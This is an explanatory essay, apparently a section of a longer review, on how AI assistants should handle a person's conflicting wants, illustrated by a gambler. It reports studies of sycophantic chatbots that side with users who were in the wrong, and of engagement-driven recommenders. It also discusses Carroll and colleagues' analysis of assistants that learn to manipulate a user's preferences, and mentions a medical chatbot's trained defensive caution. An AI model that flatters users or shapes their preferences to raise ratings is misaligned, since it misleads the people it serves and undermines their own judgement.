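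The gambler could ask an assistant what £50 a week comes to over ten years, and learn that it is £26,000. Such information mostly helps his considered values, because his craving doesn't depend on what he believes about betting, though he could also ask for tonight's odds, which would help him act on the craving. An assistant that plans and acts for him helps whichever desire he has when he gives the instructions. On Monday it could fill in the bank's form to block his gambling payments, and on Friday it could open an account with a new bookmaker. Faster help probably favours the craving, because a few dull steps between wanting a bet and placing one give the craving time to pass.

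People already find more reasons for their own side than for the other, and an assistant that supplies arguments whenever the gambler asks will strengthen whichever side he is on that evening. Many systems also learn from what people choose and then offer them more of it, which favours the desire behind most of the recorded choices. The gambler may click on dozens of bets on a Friday night, all of them recorded, but no website records the resolution to stop that he makes once a week at home.

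### Learning from a divided person

A party guest eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps without quite meaning to. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping somebody would move it out of reach. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) that websites can make this mistake even if their owners only want to make users happy.

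In their model, a person looks at items such as posts or videos one after another. The person's reflective side gets an average value *v* from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability *q* that it still wants more. Every item also costs *W*, the value of whatever else the person could be doing. The impulsive side reacts only to the item in front of it. With probability *p*, it likes that item enough for the person to go on to the next one without stopping to think. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content. The expected number of items in a visit is

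T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

and the expected net benefit to the reflective side is

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first part of each formula covers the items that the reflective side wants. The second part covers the items that the person looks at afterwards because the impulsive side keeps going, which take up time but bring no benefit. The reflective side can work this out beforehand, so the person stays away if *S* would be negative.

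Suppose that *W* is 1, *v* is 1.5 and *q* is 0.8, and that the website makes its content steadily more moreish.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Items per visit | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 0.67 | 7 | 0.5 |
| 0.71 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0 (a visit would last 8) | 0 (a visit would cost 0.5) |

The website's owners see only how many items the user consumes per visit. When that number rises from 5 to 7, they could easily believe they are pleasing the user, but the user's benefit has dropped from 2.5 to 0.5. If they choose the content that produces the longest visits, visits will reach 7.5 items and be worth nothing to the user. If the content made the user want even more, the user would suddenly give up the site.

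Longer visits can also be a good sign. If the content had no moreishness but held the reflective side's interest for longer, with *q* at about 0.86, the user would also look at 7 items and gain 3.5. The owners couldn't tell from the length of the visit which case they were seeing.

Moreish content isn't always bad in this model either. If more moreish content is also better, so that *v* is 1.5 + *p*, the user's benefit rises to about 4.0 at 6.2 items per visit, then falls, reaching zero at 11.9 items. Some temptation helps the user in this case, but a website that maximises use will still go far past the point where the user benefits most.

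The user in the model has unusual foresight, which limits the damage. The gym members in Carrera and colleagues' study recognised only about a third of their own bias. A user who thinks that *p* is 0.5 when it is 0.75 expects to gain 1.5 from each visit but loses 0.5, and may keep coming back for a long time before noticing. The model also rests on the assumption that the reflective side's preferences are the person's real ones, which would favour the side of Huck Finn that wanted to hand Jim over.

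A more capable system wouldn't solve the problem if it still learned only from behaviour. It would more quickly find the content that produces 7.5 items. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that even a browser extension working on the user's behalf would have the same difficulty if it reordered posts using only the user's past activity.

### Clicks and stated preferences

Social media companies rank posts mainly by predicting whether a person will click on them, reply or linger. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the tweets Twitter's algorithm selected with what people said they wanted to see. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from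 accounts each person followed, mixed the two sets, and asked, among other things, whether the person wanted to see tweets like each one.

People rated the tweets chosen by the algorithm very slightly higher overall than the latest tweets from accounts they followed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the latest political tweets from those accounts. The algorithm's political tweets expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations, and left readers angrier, by 0.37. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. People apparently spent that extra time without seeing much more of what they said they wanted, and they saw less of it in politics.

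Milli and colleagues then worked out which ten of the roughly twenty tweets each person's own answers would have selected. This selection was less angry and less partisan, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the other side was about as common as before. So asking people what they want doesn't necessarily reveal their considered values. Someone can enjoy an attack on their opponents, say they want more like it, and think on a calmer day that such attacks do harm. A larger pool might also have included civil tweets from the other side that people would have welcomed.

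It isn't clear how much less people would use a website that served their stated preferences. *Bonsai* (2025), which describes a system that builds feeds from people's written intentions, cites experiments from 2020 in which Meta moved its feeds closer to chronological order. Time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), researchers reordered people's live feeds in ways meant to reduce political division. People spent less time on Facebook and Reddit but more on X (formerly Twitter), which suggests that X's existing ranking was not the best possible for holding attention.

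*Compass* (2026) tested a way of asking people about their preferences while they scrolled. People who used it rated their scrolling as more purposeful and their time as better spent than a comparison group did, but neither difference was statistically significant. They also did not spend significantly less time watching the kinds of content they had said they wanted to avoid. Putting the questions inside the feed may still matter, since people in the comparison group had to leave the feed to adjust their preferences, and one forgot that this was possible.

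### Becoming dependent on a chatbot

A chatbot can keep people's attention by being good company. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

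People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the study lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it, even after adjusting for their starting levels. They also reported more problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use that harms the person. But the researchers didn't assign people to long or short conversations, so people who were becoming dependent may simply have talked for longer. Participants used the chatbot for an average of only 5.3 minutes a day, and their average dependence was low, at 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

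The comparisons between randomly assigned groups are less alarming. Among people who spent similar amounts of time with the chatbot, those with the expressive voice scored 0.11 points lower on dependence than those who used text, and those with the neutral voice scored 0.07 points lower. People who discussed personal topics scored 0.06 points lower than those with a free choice. But the expressive voice led people to use the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text, so adjusting for time hides any harm the voice did by lengthening the conversations. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether they would have been better off without one.

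*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes an experiment that varied how much an AI model tried to form a relationship with its user. After a month, relationship-seeking had made no detectable difference to people's emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, interval −0.05 to 0.05) or social health (0.04, interval −0.02 to 0.10). Relationship-seeking models made people feel 2.5 percentage points better at the time than models that avoided relationships, but this benefit shrank as the sessions went on.

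A month may be too short to reveal the main effects. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports a survey of 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and a follow-up with 439 of them about a year later. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower well-being, apparently because these users had less contact with other people. But nearly two-thirds of the original group had dropped out, and people who were becoming isolated for other reasons may have turned to chatbots for company.

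Emotional dependence also doesn't have to come from impulse, since a lonely person might decide after careful thought that a chatbot is the best company available. To tell the difference, researchers would need to know how much each person had wanted to use the chatbot before starting, which isn't one of the four outcomes Fang and colleagues measured.

### Advice that takes the user's side

People who ask for advice in the middle of a quarrel often want to hear that they are right. AI researchers call a model's tendency to flatter or agree too readily "sycophancy". Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 AI models and found that they approved of what a user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had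 voted that the writer was in the wrong. Some of these answers may not have been flattery, since the researchers chose only posts where the forum had ruled against the writer, and the forum may sometimes have been too harsh.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. Participants received either flattering answers, which approved of their behaviour, or critical ones. In two experiments, they imagined being the person at fault in somebody else's conflict. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The table shows the difference flattery made to their ratings on seven-point scales.

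| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, answer labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller in real conflicts, perhaps because people know much more about their own quarrels than about a stranger's. Flattery also affected what participants wrote to the other person. About 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

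The experiments had no neutral condition, because people tended to take neutral answers as approval. Some of the difference may therefore be because criticism made people more apologetic, not because flattery made them less so. No outsider had judged the participants' own conflicts in the third experiment, so some participants may have been right to feel surer of themselves. Cheng and colleagues measured these attitudes immediately after the answers, and people may well have felt less strongly by the next day.

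Participants rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the model more, and were about 13% more willing to return to it. Many called it objective or fair. People trusted the same answer less when the researchers labelled it as coming from AI rather than a human, but it changed their judgement just as much.

A system that learns from such ratings would probably learn to flatter. If the gambler told it that he deserved a bet after a hard week, it would agree, and that evening he would think it was a good assistant. He could better judge whether it had helped on Monday, when he was calm, but websites usually ask for a rating at the end of the conversation.

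### Handing over a decision

Experiments can show how an answer affects people, but not how often they ask for that kind of help. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where several of the researchers work. They used AI models to find conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements with the assistant's, or lead the user to act against their own values. They didn't count every loss of skill as a harm. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because they rely on GPS hasn't lost anything they need to live by their values.

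Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. When the researchers included moderate cases, they found at least one of the three problems in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those on software development. Some users asked the assistant to write every message in a romance, and it supplied the exact wording, the emojis and the number of hours to wait before replying.

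The classifications are approximate. The AI model's severity ratings were within one level of a human rater's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

About one in 5,600 conversations (0.018%) showed signs that a user had actually acted against their values. Typically, the user had sent a partner or relative a message drafted by the assistant and then regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". The true rate is probably higher, because few people would return to a chatbot to report that they regretted its advice. The researchers found no clear case of a user adopting a value judgement that wasn't their own, but such a change would be especially hard to see in a single conversation.

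Sharma and colleagues also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users approved of conversations with a moderate or severe risk more often than of conversations in general. Approval was well below average when there were signs that the user had already acted against their values, but it stayed above average when the user had adopted a false belief, presumably because they hadn't realised it was false.

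These ratings don't establish that people enjoy this kind of help at first and regret it later, because they came from different conversations and the researchers didn't go back to the same users afterwards. The low ratings are also partly due to how the researchers defined the category, since they often used a user's regret to identify actions against that user's values. The ratings show that approval at the time is a poor guide to harm, but not how often people change their minds.

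Developers often use such judgements to train a preference model, which predicts the answers people would prefer and guides the assistant's training. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 invented conversations that invited the assistant to take over. Selecting the answers that the preference model scored highest barely changed the rate of harmful answers. That is better than raw approval would suggest, but training an assistant with this model wouldn't reliably eliminate harmful answers.

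### Accepting an answer without checking it

People can let an AI system judge for them without any strong feeling. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) distinguishes using a calculator for a sum from "cognitive surrender", Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave's term for people adopting an AI system's answer as their own with little scrutiny. In "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial" (2026), Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people problems like the bat-and-ball problem and secretly controlled whether an AI assistant gave the right answer. In their first experiment, access to the assistant raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered accuracy by 15 points when it was wrong. Access also made people more confident, even after errors.

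People who scored higher on a reasoning test were less likely to go along with the assistant's mistakes, so AI help may be safest for those who need it least. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* links generative AI to less time spent on maths problems and less lasting knowledge, which suggests that relying on AI could also weaken people's own abilities. The pattern varied with students' age and supervision, and earlier tools such as calculators and search engines had not produced the same decline.

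According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), AI advice has this effect even when the advice is wrong and people earn money for accuracy. This could matter for values as well as facts. Suppose a woman can't choose between two careers and an assistant recommends one. If she stops saying that she doesn't know, her preferences will look more settled, even though she hasn't thought about them any further. But people may take more care over their own careers than over puzzles in an experiment.

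Advice can also serve somebody else's aims. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports an experiment that gave some patients access to a chatbot, which about 17% of them used. Access changed what patients asked their doctors for. Patients with access were also less satisfied, found communication with the doctor less smooth and were less inclined to follow medical advice. The paper attributes the direction of these changes to defensive caution that developers had trained into the chatbot. A patient who follows such advice may be adopting a company's attitude to risk without considering it, rather than acting on an impulse.

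### Help towards a chosen goal

The evidence looks better when people ask for help with a goal they have already chosen. In Madrid, Eduardo Olano-Espinosa and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 513 smokers who wanted to quit to either a chatbot or the usual help from doctors and nurses. After six months, tests confirmed that 26.0% of the chatbot group and 18.8% of the usual-care group had quit. The difference was barely statistically significant, but the outcome suits this question because the smokers had chosen the goal beforehand and the researchers verified whether they had reached it.

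Evidence on drinking is weaker. In 2021, Judith Prochaska and colleagues tested a chatbot called Woebot with 180 people who had problems with alcohol or other drugs. After eight weeks, users reported a larger drop in how often they drank or took drugs than people on a waiting list did. But people on a waiting list may put off changing until their turn comes, and the researchers relied on participants' own reports.

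The longest of these trials concerned weight and exercise. In "An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program" (2025), Nestoras Mathioudakis and colleagues studied 368 adults at risk of diabetes. They referred half to programmes with human coaches and half to an app that learned when and how to prompt each person. After 12 months, 31.9% of those referred to human coaches and 31.7% of those referred to the app had met a target based on weight, activity and blood sugar. The app did about as well as human coaching, but the trial had no untreated group, so it doesn't show how much either helped. The app learned from behaviour, as a social media feed does, but its designers gave it a goal that the participants shared.

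Conversation may add less than these results suggest. In 2025, Matthew Jörke and colleagues tested an exercise app called Bloom for four weeks with 54 people, half of whom had a version with an AI coach. Both groups became more active, with no significant difference between them. Those with the coach enjoyed exercise more and believed more strongly that it was good for them, which might help them to continue, but four weeks is too short to tell. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) describes a disappointing seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot. Participants received weekly vouchers for taking part, which could have kept them involved regardless of the chatbot, and technical faults sometimes made it unusable.

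The best-known example of outside help with saving involves no AI. In "Save More Tomorrow" (2004), Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi described workers who agreed in advance to put part of each future pay rise into their pensions. Those who joined increased their saving from 3.5% to 13.6% of their pay in 40 months. They had chosen to join, so they may have been unusually keen to save. But the plan shows that carrying out a calm decision automatically can be very useful, and an AI assistant could do the same for decisions that employers' schemes don't cover.

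Other trials have measured how people feel, which is easier to record but less closely tied to how they act. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a study, offered to 5,960 American adults, that compared an ordinary chatbot with two versions designed to help people prepare for a doctor's visit. People who used the specialised versions were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask. They answered the survey straight after the conversation, so we don't know whether they later asked their questions. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested for six weeks whether an AI coach improved American students' well-being or prevented a decline. A student's well-being could improve without any change in how closely they live by their values.

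### Help with thinking something through

An AI system can also argue against the person using it. In "Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI" (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. An AI model then responded to their reasons in a short conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still that much lower two months later.

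This is some of the best evidence that AI help can have a lasting effect on what people think. But the researchers had told the model which way to argue, and it could presumably have argued the other side too. The conversations were also about facts, and changing what a person believes may not change what they want. A gambler who learns that his betting system can't work may give up the system and still want to bet.

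In "AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation" (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues tested a system that helps small groups discuss political questions. Each person wrote an opinion, and the system drafted a statement that it predicted the whole group would support. The group then criticised the draft, and the system revised it. British participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups tended to be less divided afterwards.

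People may have moved closer together because they understood one another better. They may also have been drawn to a well-written compromise, since the system chose statements by predicting approval. That agreement was between people, while the gambler disagrees with himself between Monday and Friday. An assistant could in principle collect his views on both days and draft a similar compromise that he would accept on both. If he would accept it only because it allowed a small bet every Friday, his views would be more coherent, but he might have given up more of his resolution than he would like.

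### Effects over several years

None of these studies of AI systems followed people for much more than a year, and none was designed to test whether AI help makes a person's values more coherent. Researchers could give regular users and non-users the budget choices that economists use to test GARP, and repeat the test every year. They could also ask people what they care about before those people start using an assistant, then compare the answers with what they later do. The Madrid trial comes close to this for one goal, but it did not measure how the smokers ranked that goal against others.

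Even a clear rise in coherence would be hard to interpret. An assistant that orders the same groceries every week will give its user a perfect GARP score, because the user never picks one basket over another, and will make his preferences look perfectly stable. But after five years he may no longer like half of the groceries, and may not have noticed because he never has to choose.

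## What should an AI assistant do when a person's wants conflict?

Suppose the gambler has an AI assistant that can change the settings on his phone. On Monday, he tells it to block every betting site and not to lift the block just because he asks. On Friday night, he messages it from the pub and tells it to lift the block. The assistant can't follow both instructions.

An AI assistant could obey a person's latest request or hold to their earlier plan. It could also try to do what they would want on ideal reflection, or help them decide, using a delay or conditions they set earlier. The right response seems to depend on why they are asking.

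| Policy | He fancies a bet on tonight's match | The block also stops him reading football news | He has paid his debts and agreed a £5 weekly limit with his wife |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the latest request | Lifts the block | Lifts the block | Lifts the block |
| Hold to the earlier plan | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Do what he would want on ideal reflection | Probably refuses | Unblocks the news sites | Lifts the block if he would keep to £5 |
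| Help him decide | Waits until Saturday, as he arranged | Unblocks the news sites | Checks with his wife, if he made that a condition |

### Obeying the latest request

An assistant that follows a person's latest request only has to understand what the person is asking for now. This works well for most requests. People change their minds for good reasons, and few would want to explain to an assistant why they are moving a dentist's appointment.

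But if the assistant always obeys the latest request, the gambler can't use it to restrain himself, which is what he wanted it for on Monday. Wrongly lifting the block is also worse than wrongly keeping it, because he could lose the rent before he changes his mind again, rather than miss an evening's betting.

The assistant might try to learn from his past behaviour which instruction reflects what he really wants. As Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain, AI researchers often assume that people usually choose what they value most but make random errors. In the most common model, the probability of a choice *c* is proportional to

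exp(β × U(*c*)),

where U(*c*) is the choice's expected value to the person and β is higher for people who make fewer errors. If the gambler bets on nine Fridays out of ten, the model implies that he values betting more than staying in, by ln(9)/β, or about 2.2/β. The one Friday he stayed in then counts as the mistake.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite work by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showing that the same behaviour would fit someone trying to get what he least wanted. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule this out. So before the assistant could learn the gambler's values from his bets, it would have to assume which bets were lapses.

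### Holding to the earlier plan

To hold to Monday's plan, the assistant needs to know that the gambler meant it to apply even if he later objected, and that nothing important has changed since. Britain's GAMSTOP scheme already lets people make this kind of commitment. They can ban themselves from licensed gambling websites for six months, one year or five years, and they can't cancel the ban early.

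Similarly, some people with bipolar disorder want to sign a document while they are well, asking for treatment during a later episode even if they refuse it at the time. In 2021, Tania Gergel and colleagues reported that 82% of 565 people with the disorder who answered a British survey supported the idea, though supporters may have been more willing to answer.

However, a plan made calmly can still be bad. Someone with anorexia might calmly tell an assistant on Monday to refuse her food orders, then be hungry enough on Friday to ask for a meal. If the assistant held to the plan, it would be reinforcing her illness. Plans can also fail in smaller ways. For example, the gambler didn't foresee on Monday that the block would stop him reading the news. An expiry date limits the damage, but the person still has to live with the plan until then.

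### Acting on what he would want after ideal reflection

An assistant that knew what the gambler would want on ideal reflection could handle all three of his possible reasons well. But it would need to predict how he would reason with full information, and decide which of his wishes about his own desires to respect. Philosophers don't agree on how to idealise a person, and the assistant may have little evidence beyond his messages. It might also mistake its designers' values for his, since people tend to see the parts they approve of in someone as that person's true self. If it were wrong about what he would want, he would struggle to correct it, because it could attribute any objection to his craving.

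Even Yudkowsky warned against extrapolating a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. He thought people aren't reliable enough at it and are too inclined to interfere in other people's lives for those people's own good. In his view, a friend who has heard the argument and still disagrees should have the final say. He accepted some exceptions, such as parents and their children.

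Yudkowsky didn't think the same rule should apply to a machine with a genie's powers. Suppose a genie warns Fred that his wish is dangerous, and Fred tells it to stop arguing and follow orders. If the genie then granted the wish and Fred died as a result, Yudkowsky wouldn't call that help.

Today's assistants seem to know the gambler more as the friend does than as the genie does, since they can't inspect his mind the way Yudkowsky's imagined AI inspects Fred's. They may have learned a tendency to interfere from people, though they didn't evolve one, and their makers may have commercial reasons to influence the gambler.

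Whether the gambler would "readily agree" depends on when we ask him. On Monday he would agree to keep the block, but on Friday he disagrees even after hearing the argument. So the assistant can't use Yudkowsky's warning to decide which day's instruction to follow. The warning does count against doing something he accepted on neither day, such as moving all his savings into his wife's account.

Yudkowsky's cheesecake example relies on the rule that a distant extrapolation of what people would want should justify blocking an action more readily than requiring one. He was writing about humankind as a whole, but the rule can also apply to one person. The assistant could then delay the gambler's bet even if it had only fairly weak evidence that he would regret it, but it would need much stronger evidence to sign him up for an accountancy course.

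When a person has only two options, vetoing one amounts to commanding the other. If an assistant stopped Emily, the student in Arpaly's example, from leaving her doctorate, it would in effect be telling her to finish it.

### When the assistant can change what he wants

An assistant that talks to the gambler every day may also influence what he wants. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If its developers had trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it might have learned that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. She would end up content with her diet, but she might have been horrified by that outcome when she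 gave the first instruction.

Carroll and colleagues use θ for a person's state of mind, which includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. They write R_θ for how the person in that state would rate what the assistant does. One possible aim is to add up the person's ratings at the time of each step,

R_θ₀(step 0) + R_θ₁(step 1) + R_θ₂(step 2) + …

Another is to judge every step by the state they started in, using R_θ₀ throughout.

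To show what can go wrong, Carroll and colleagues imagine an assistant that can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at +100. Leaving him alone scores 0, while ten exposures score −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 by his ratings at the time of each exposure. An assistant that maximised this total would convert him whenever it planned for more than two steps. Planning over a shorter period would protect Bob, but Carroll and colleagues argue that it can create other incentives to influence people.

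Using Bob's initial ratings would also protect him, but only because he started out disliking conspiracy theories. If he had already believed in them, the assistant would have kept supplying conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with the example of a therapy chatbot. The chatbot learns a man's preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then encourages those patterns, although he would eventually have questioned them.

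For the gambler, the result would depend on when he set up the assistant. If it learned his preferences on a Monday, it would keep the block, but if it learned them on a Friday, it would keep helping him bet. If it instead maximised his satisfaction, either at the time or at the end, it might do best by talking him out of his guilt until he became like Frankfurt's willing addict.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards for choosing among a person's past, present and future wants. They designed one of these standards to reward influence only when it was unambiguously desirable. Every standard either encouraged the assistant to influence the person in ways they might not want or made it so cautious that it would do nothing in many situations.

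They also point out that the ratings alone may not show which standard is right. Suppose the assistant had instead introduced Bob to opera, which he hated at first and then came to love. The ratings could be identical, but many people would now trust his later ones more.

They are still cautiously optimistic, because people generally manage to help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

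### The standards of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that satisfying preferences is the wrong aim for an assistant. A person's preferences change and conflict across situations, so it is unclear what satisfying them would mean. People also construct their preferences from reasons and values, which may not be comparable on a single scale. The gambler may have no common measure for excitement and his wife's trust. Even if his preferences were perfectly consistent, they might not be acceptable.

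One proposal is that a general-purpose assistant should follow the standards of a good assistant, which everyone with a relevant stake would negotiate and agree on. We already have some idea of these standards for people. Suppose a man asks his secretary to look after his credit card during the office party. A good secretary wouldn't give it back at midnight because he wanted to buy champagne for everyone, but she would if he needed a taxi to hospital. She only needs a fair idea of why he gave her the card, not a theory of his ideal preferences.

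This seems more promising than trying to find the gambler's one true set of preferences. But most of the difficulty remains in the negotiation. The gambler, his wife, the assistant's maker and perhaps his bookmaker would want different standards, and somebody must decide who has a relevant stake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their paper as a research agenda and don't claim to have settled such questions.

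### Helping him decide

The assistant needs less information if it lets the gambler choose the rules in advance. On Monday, it could ask him how long to wait before lifting the block, what exceptions to allow, and whether anyone else should have a say. On Friday, it would need to know only what he had chosen and whether the conditions were met.

An example with invented numbers shows when a delay would help. Suppose that lifting the block because of a craving does him 50 units of harm on average, refusing when he has a good reason does 10, and making him wait a day when he has a good reason does 1. Suppose also that one craving in five outlasts the wait. If *p* is the chance that a request comes from a craving, the expected harm is 50*p* for obeying, 10(1 − *p*) for refusing, and 10*p* + (1 − *p*) for waiting.

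| Chance that a craving prompted the request | Obey at once | Refuse | Wait a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 9.9 | 1.1 |
| 20% | 10 | 8 | 2.8 |
| 80% | 40 | 2 | 8.2 |

Waiting is the best option when the chance is between about 2% and 47%. The chance is probably well above that range for a request from the pub on Friday night, and may be within it for one on Tuesday morning. He could therefore tell the assistant to refuse all requests on Friday nights and wait a day at other times.

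The gambler may choose badly, though, if he underestimates his bias, as the gym members did. If he thinks cravings prompt 40% of his requests when they prompt 70%, he will choose a one-day wait, which has an average cost of 7.3, over a refusal, which has a cost of 3. The assistant could help by showing him how often he asked on earlier Fridays and what he said about it the next day.

Letting Monday's self set the conditions could also be unfair, since if he has to wait a day to remove the block, perhaps he should have to wait a day to impose it. But he can undo a block, unlike a lost bet, which seems a good enough reason to treat them differently. And if he still wants to bet after the wait, the assistant will let him. A strong craving may last that long, or he may borrow a friend's phone and avoid the wait.

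### What developers tell their assistants to do

AI companies have published documents that describe how they want their assistants to behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) comes closest to telling an assistant to obey the latest request. It ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's fixed rules first, then its other rules, then instructions from developers who build products with its models, and then those from users. If two instructions from the same source conflict, the later one replaces the earlier one, so in a single conversation Friday's message would normally cancel Monday's. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe updates in December 2025 and August 2026, largely about teenage users, and mention no change to this rule.

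The gambler could still use the ranking to restrict his own later choices. If a developer built a blocking app and instructed the assistant to keep every block in place for a week, that instruction would outrank the gambler's. If he installed the app on Monday and asked the assistant to lift a block on Friday, the assistant should refuse.

OpenAI has also added rules that limit simple obedience. According to its release notes, an assistant that takes actions should stay within a scope agreed with the user and prefer reversible actions. Another rule, which users can't override, discourages behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

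OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company doesn't let its models choose which instructions to follow based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, because that would put OpenAI in the position of making moral decisions on a very broad scale. OpenAI also doubts that more capable models would make explicit rules unnecessary, because "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make" about ethics and values.

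Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, first published in January 2026, leaves more to the assistant's judgement. One of its two lead authors is Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher who questioned how much idealised values can settle. It asks Claude to consider what users want now, the aims behind their requests, their right to make decisions about their own lives, and their long-term wellbeing. It accepts reliance on Claude if the person "would endorse [it] on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. It also says that Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, and that people don't return to such friends out of compulsion.

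These aims conflict in the gambler's case. The constitution says people often see "enabling unhealthy patterns" as corrosive, and paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. It tells Claude to voice its concerns and then respect the user's wishes when the user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with. For the gambler, this might mean warning him and then lifting the block, though Monday's instruction was also his decision about his own life, so respecting his autonomy doesn't clearly favour either day. Anthropic admits that deciding how much latitude to give users is difficult.

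Both companies also acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe.

### Tools for reflection and their critics

Others have proposed tools that would do more to help people reflect. The research organisation Forethought has published design sketches for several, which it calls "angels-on-the-shoulder". One would help a person think through a difficult decision, and another would warn them when they were about to do something they might regret. On Friday night, the warning tool might remind the gambler that he had regretted his last three bets, then leave the choice to him. Forethought also suggests recommendation systems that aim for what users would endorse over the long term. These are all proposals, so they aren't evidence of how well such tools would work.

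One objection is that this is paternalistic, since the gambler is an adult, betting is legal, and he may not want a lecture. His request on Monday answers this objection well if the assistant only enforces what he asked for. It answers it much less well if the company turns on the warnings for everyone, because many people never change the default settings. The company could instead ask each person whether they want warnings, and about what.

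Critics also worry that users will mistake the assistant's values, or its maker's, for their own. Lawfare, a website about law and national security, argues that Anthropic's constitution reflects the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, such as individual privacy and self-determination. A tool for reflection could pass on such values through its choice of questions. If it always asked the gambler what his wife would think, and never what he enjoyed, he might change his priorities and believe he had done so entirely by himself.

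He could reduce this risk by choosing some of the questions on Monday, or by using tools from different makers. Published rules also help, because outsiders can see what the maker intended and object to it. But no maker can avoid the problem by building an assistant that always follows the latest instruction, because putting the user's present wants first is also a judgement about values.

Commercial pressure may be harder to deal with. People trust flattering assistants more and are more willing to return to them, so a company could lose users by helping them resist what they want at the time. OpenAI says it intends to optimise its models' answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on its products that doesn't benefit the user. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* adds emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models. These commitments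 are worth having, but outsiders would need to test the models to know whether OpenAI keeps them.

Competition might help, since people can leave an assistant that doesn't serve them. OpenAI relies partly on this when it gives developers broad latitude, because it expects those who restrict users too much to become less competitive. But on a Friday night, a gambler may well leave an assistant that keeps its promise to block his gambling for one that lets him bet.
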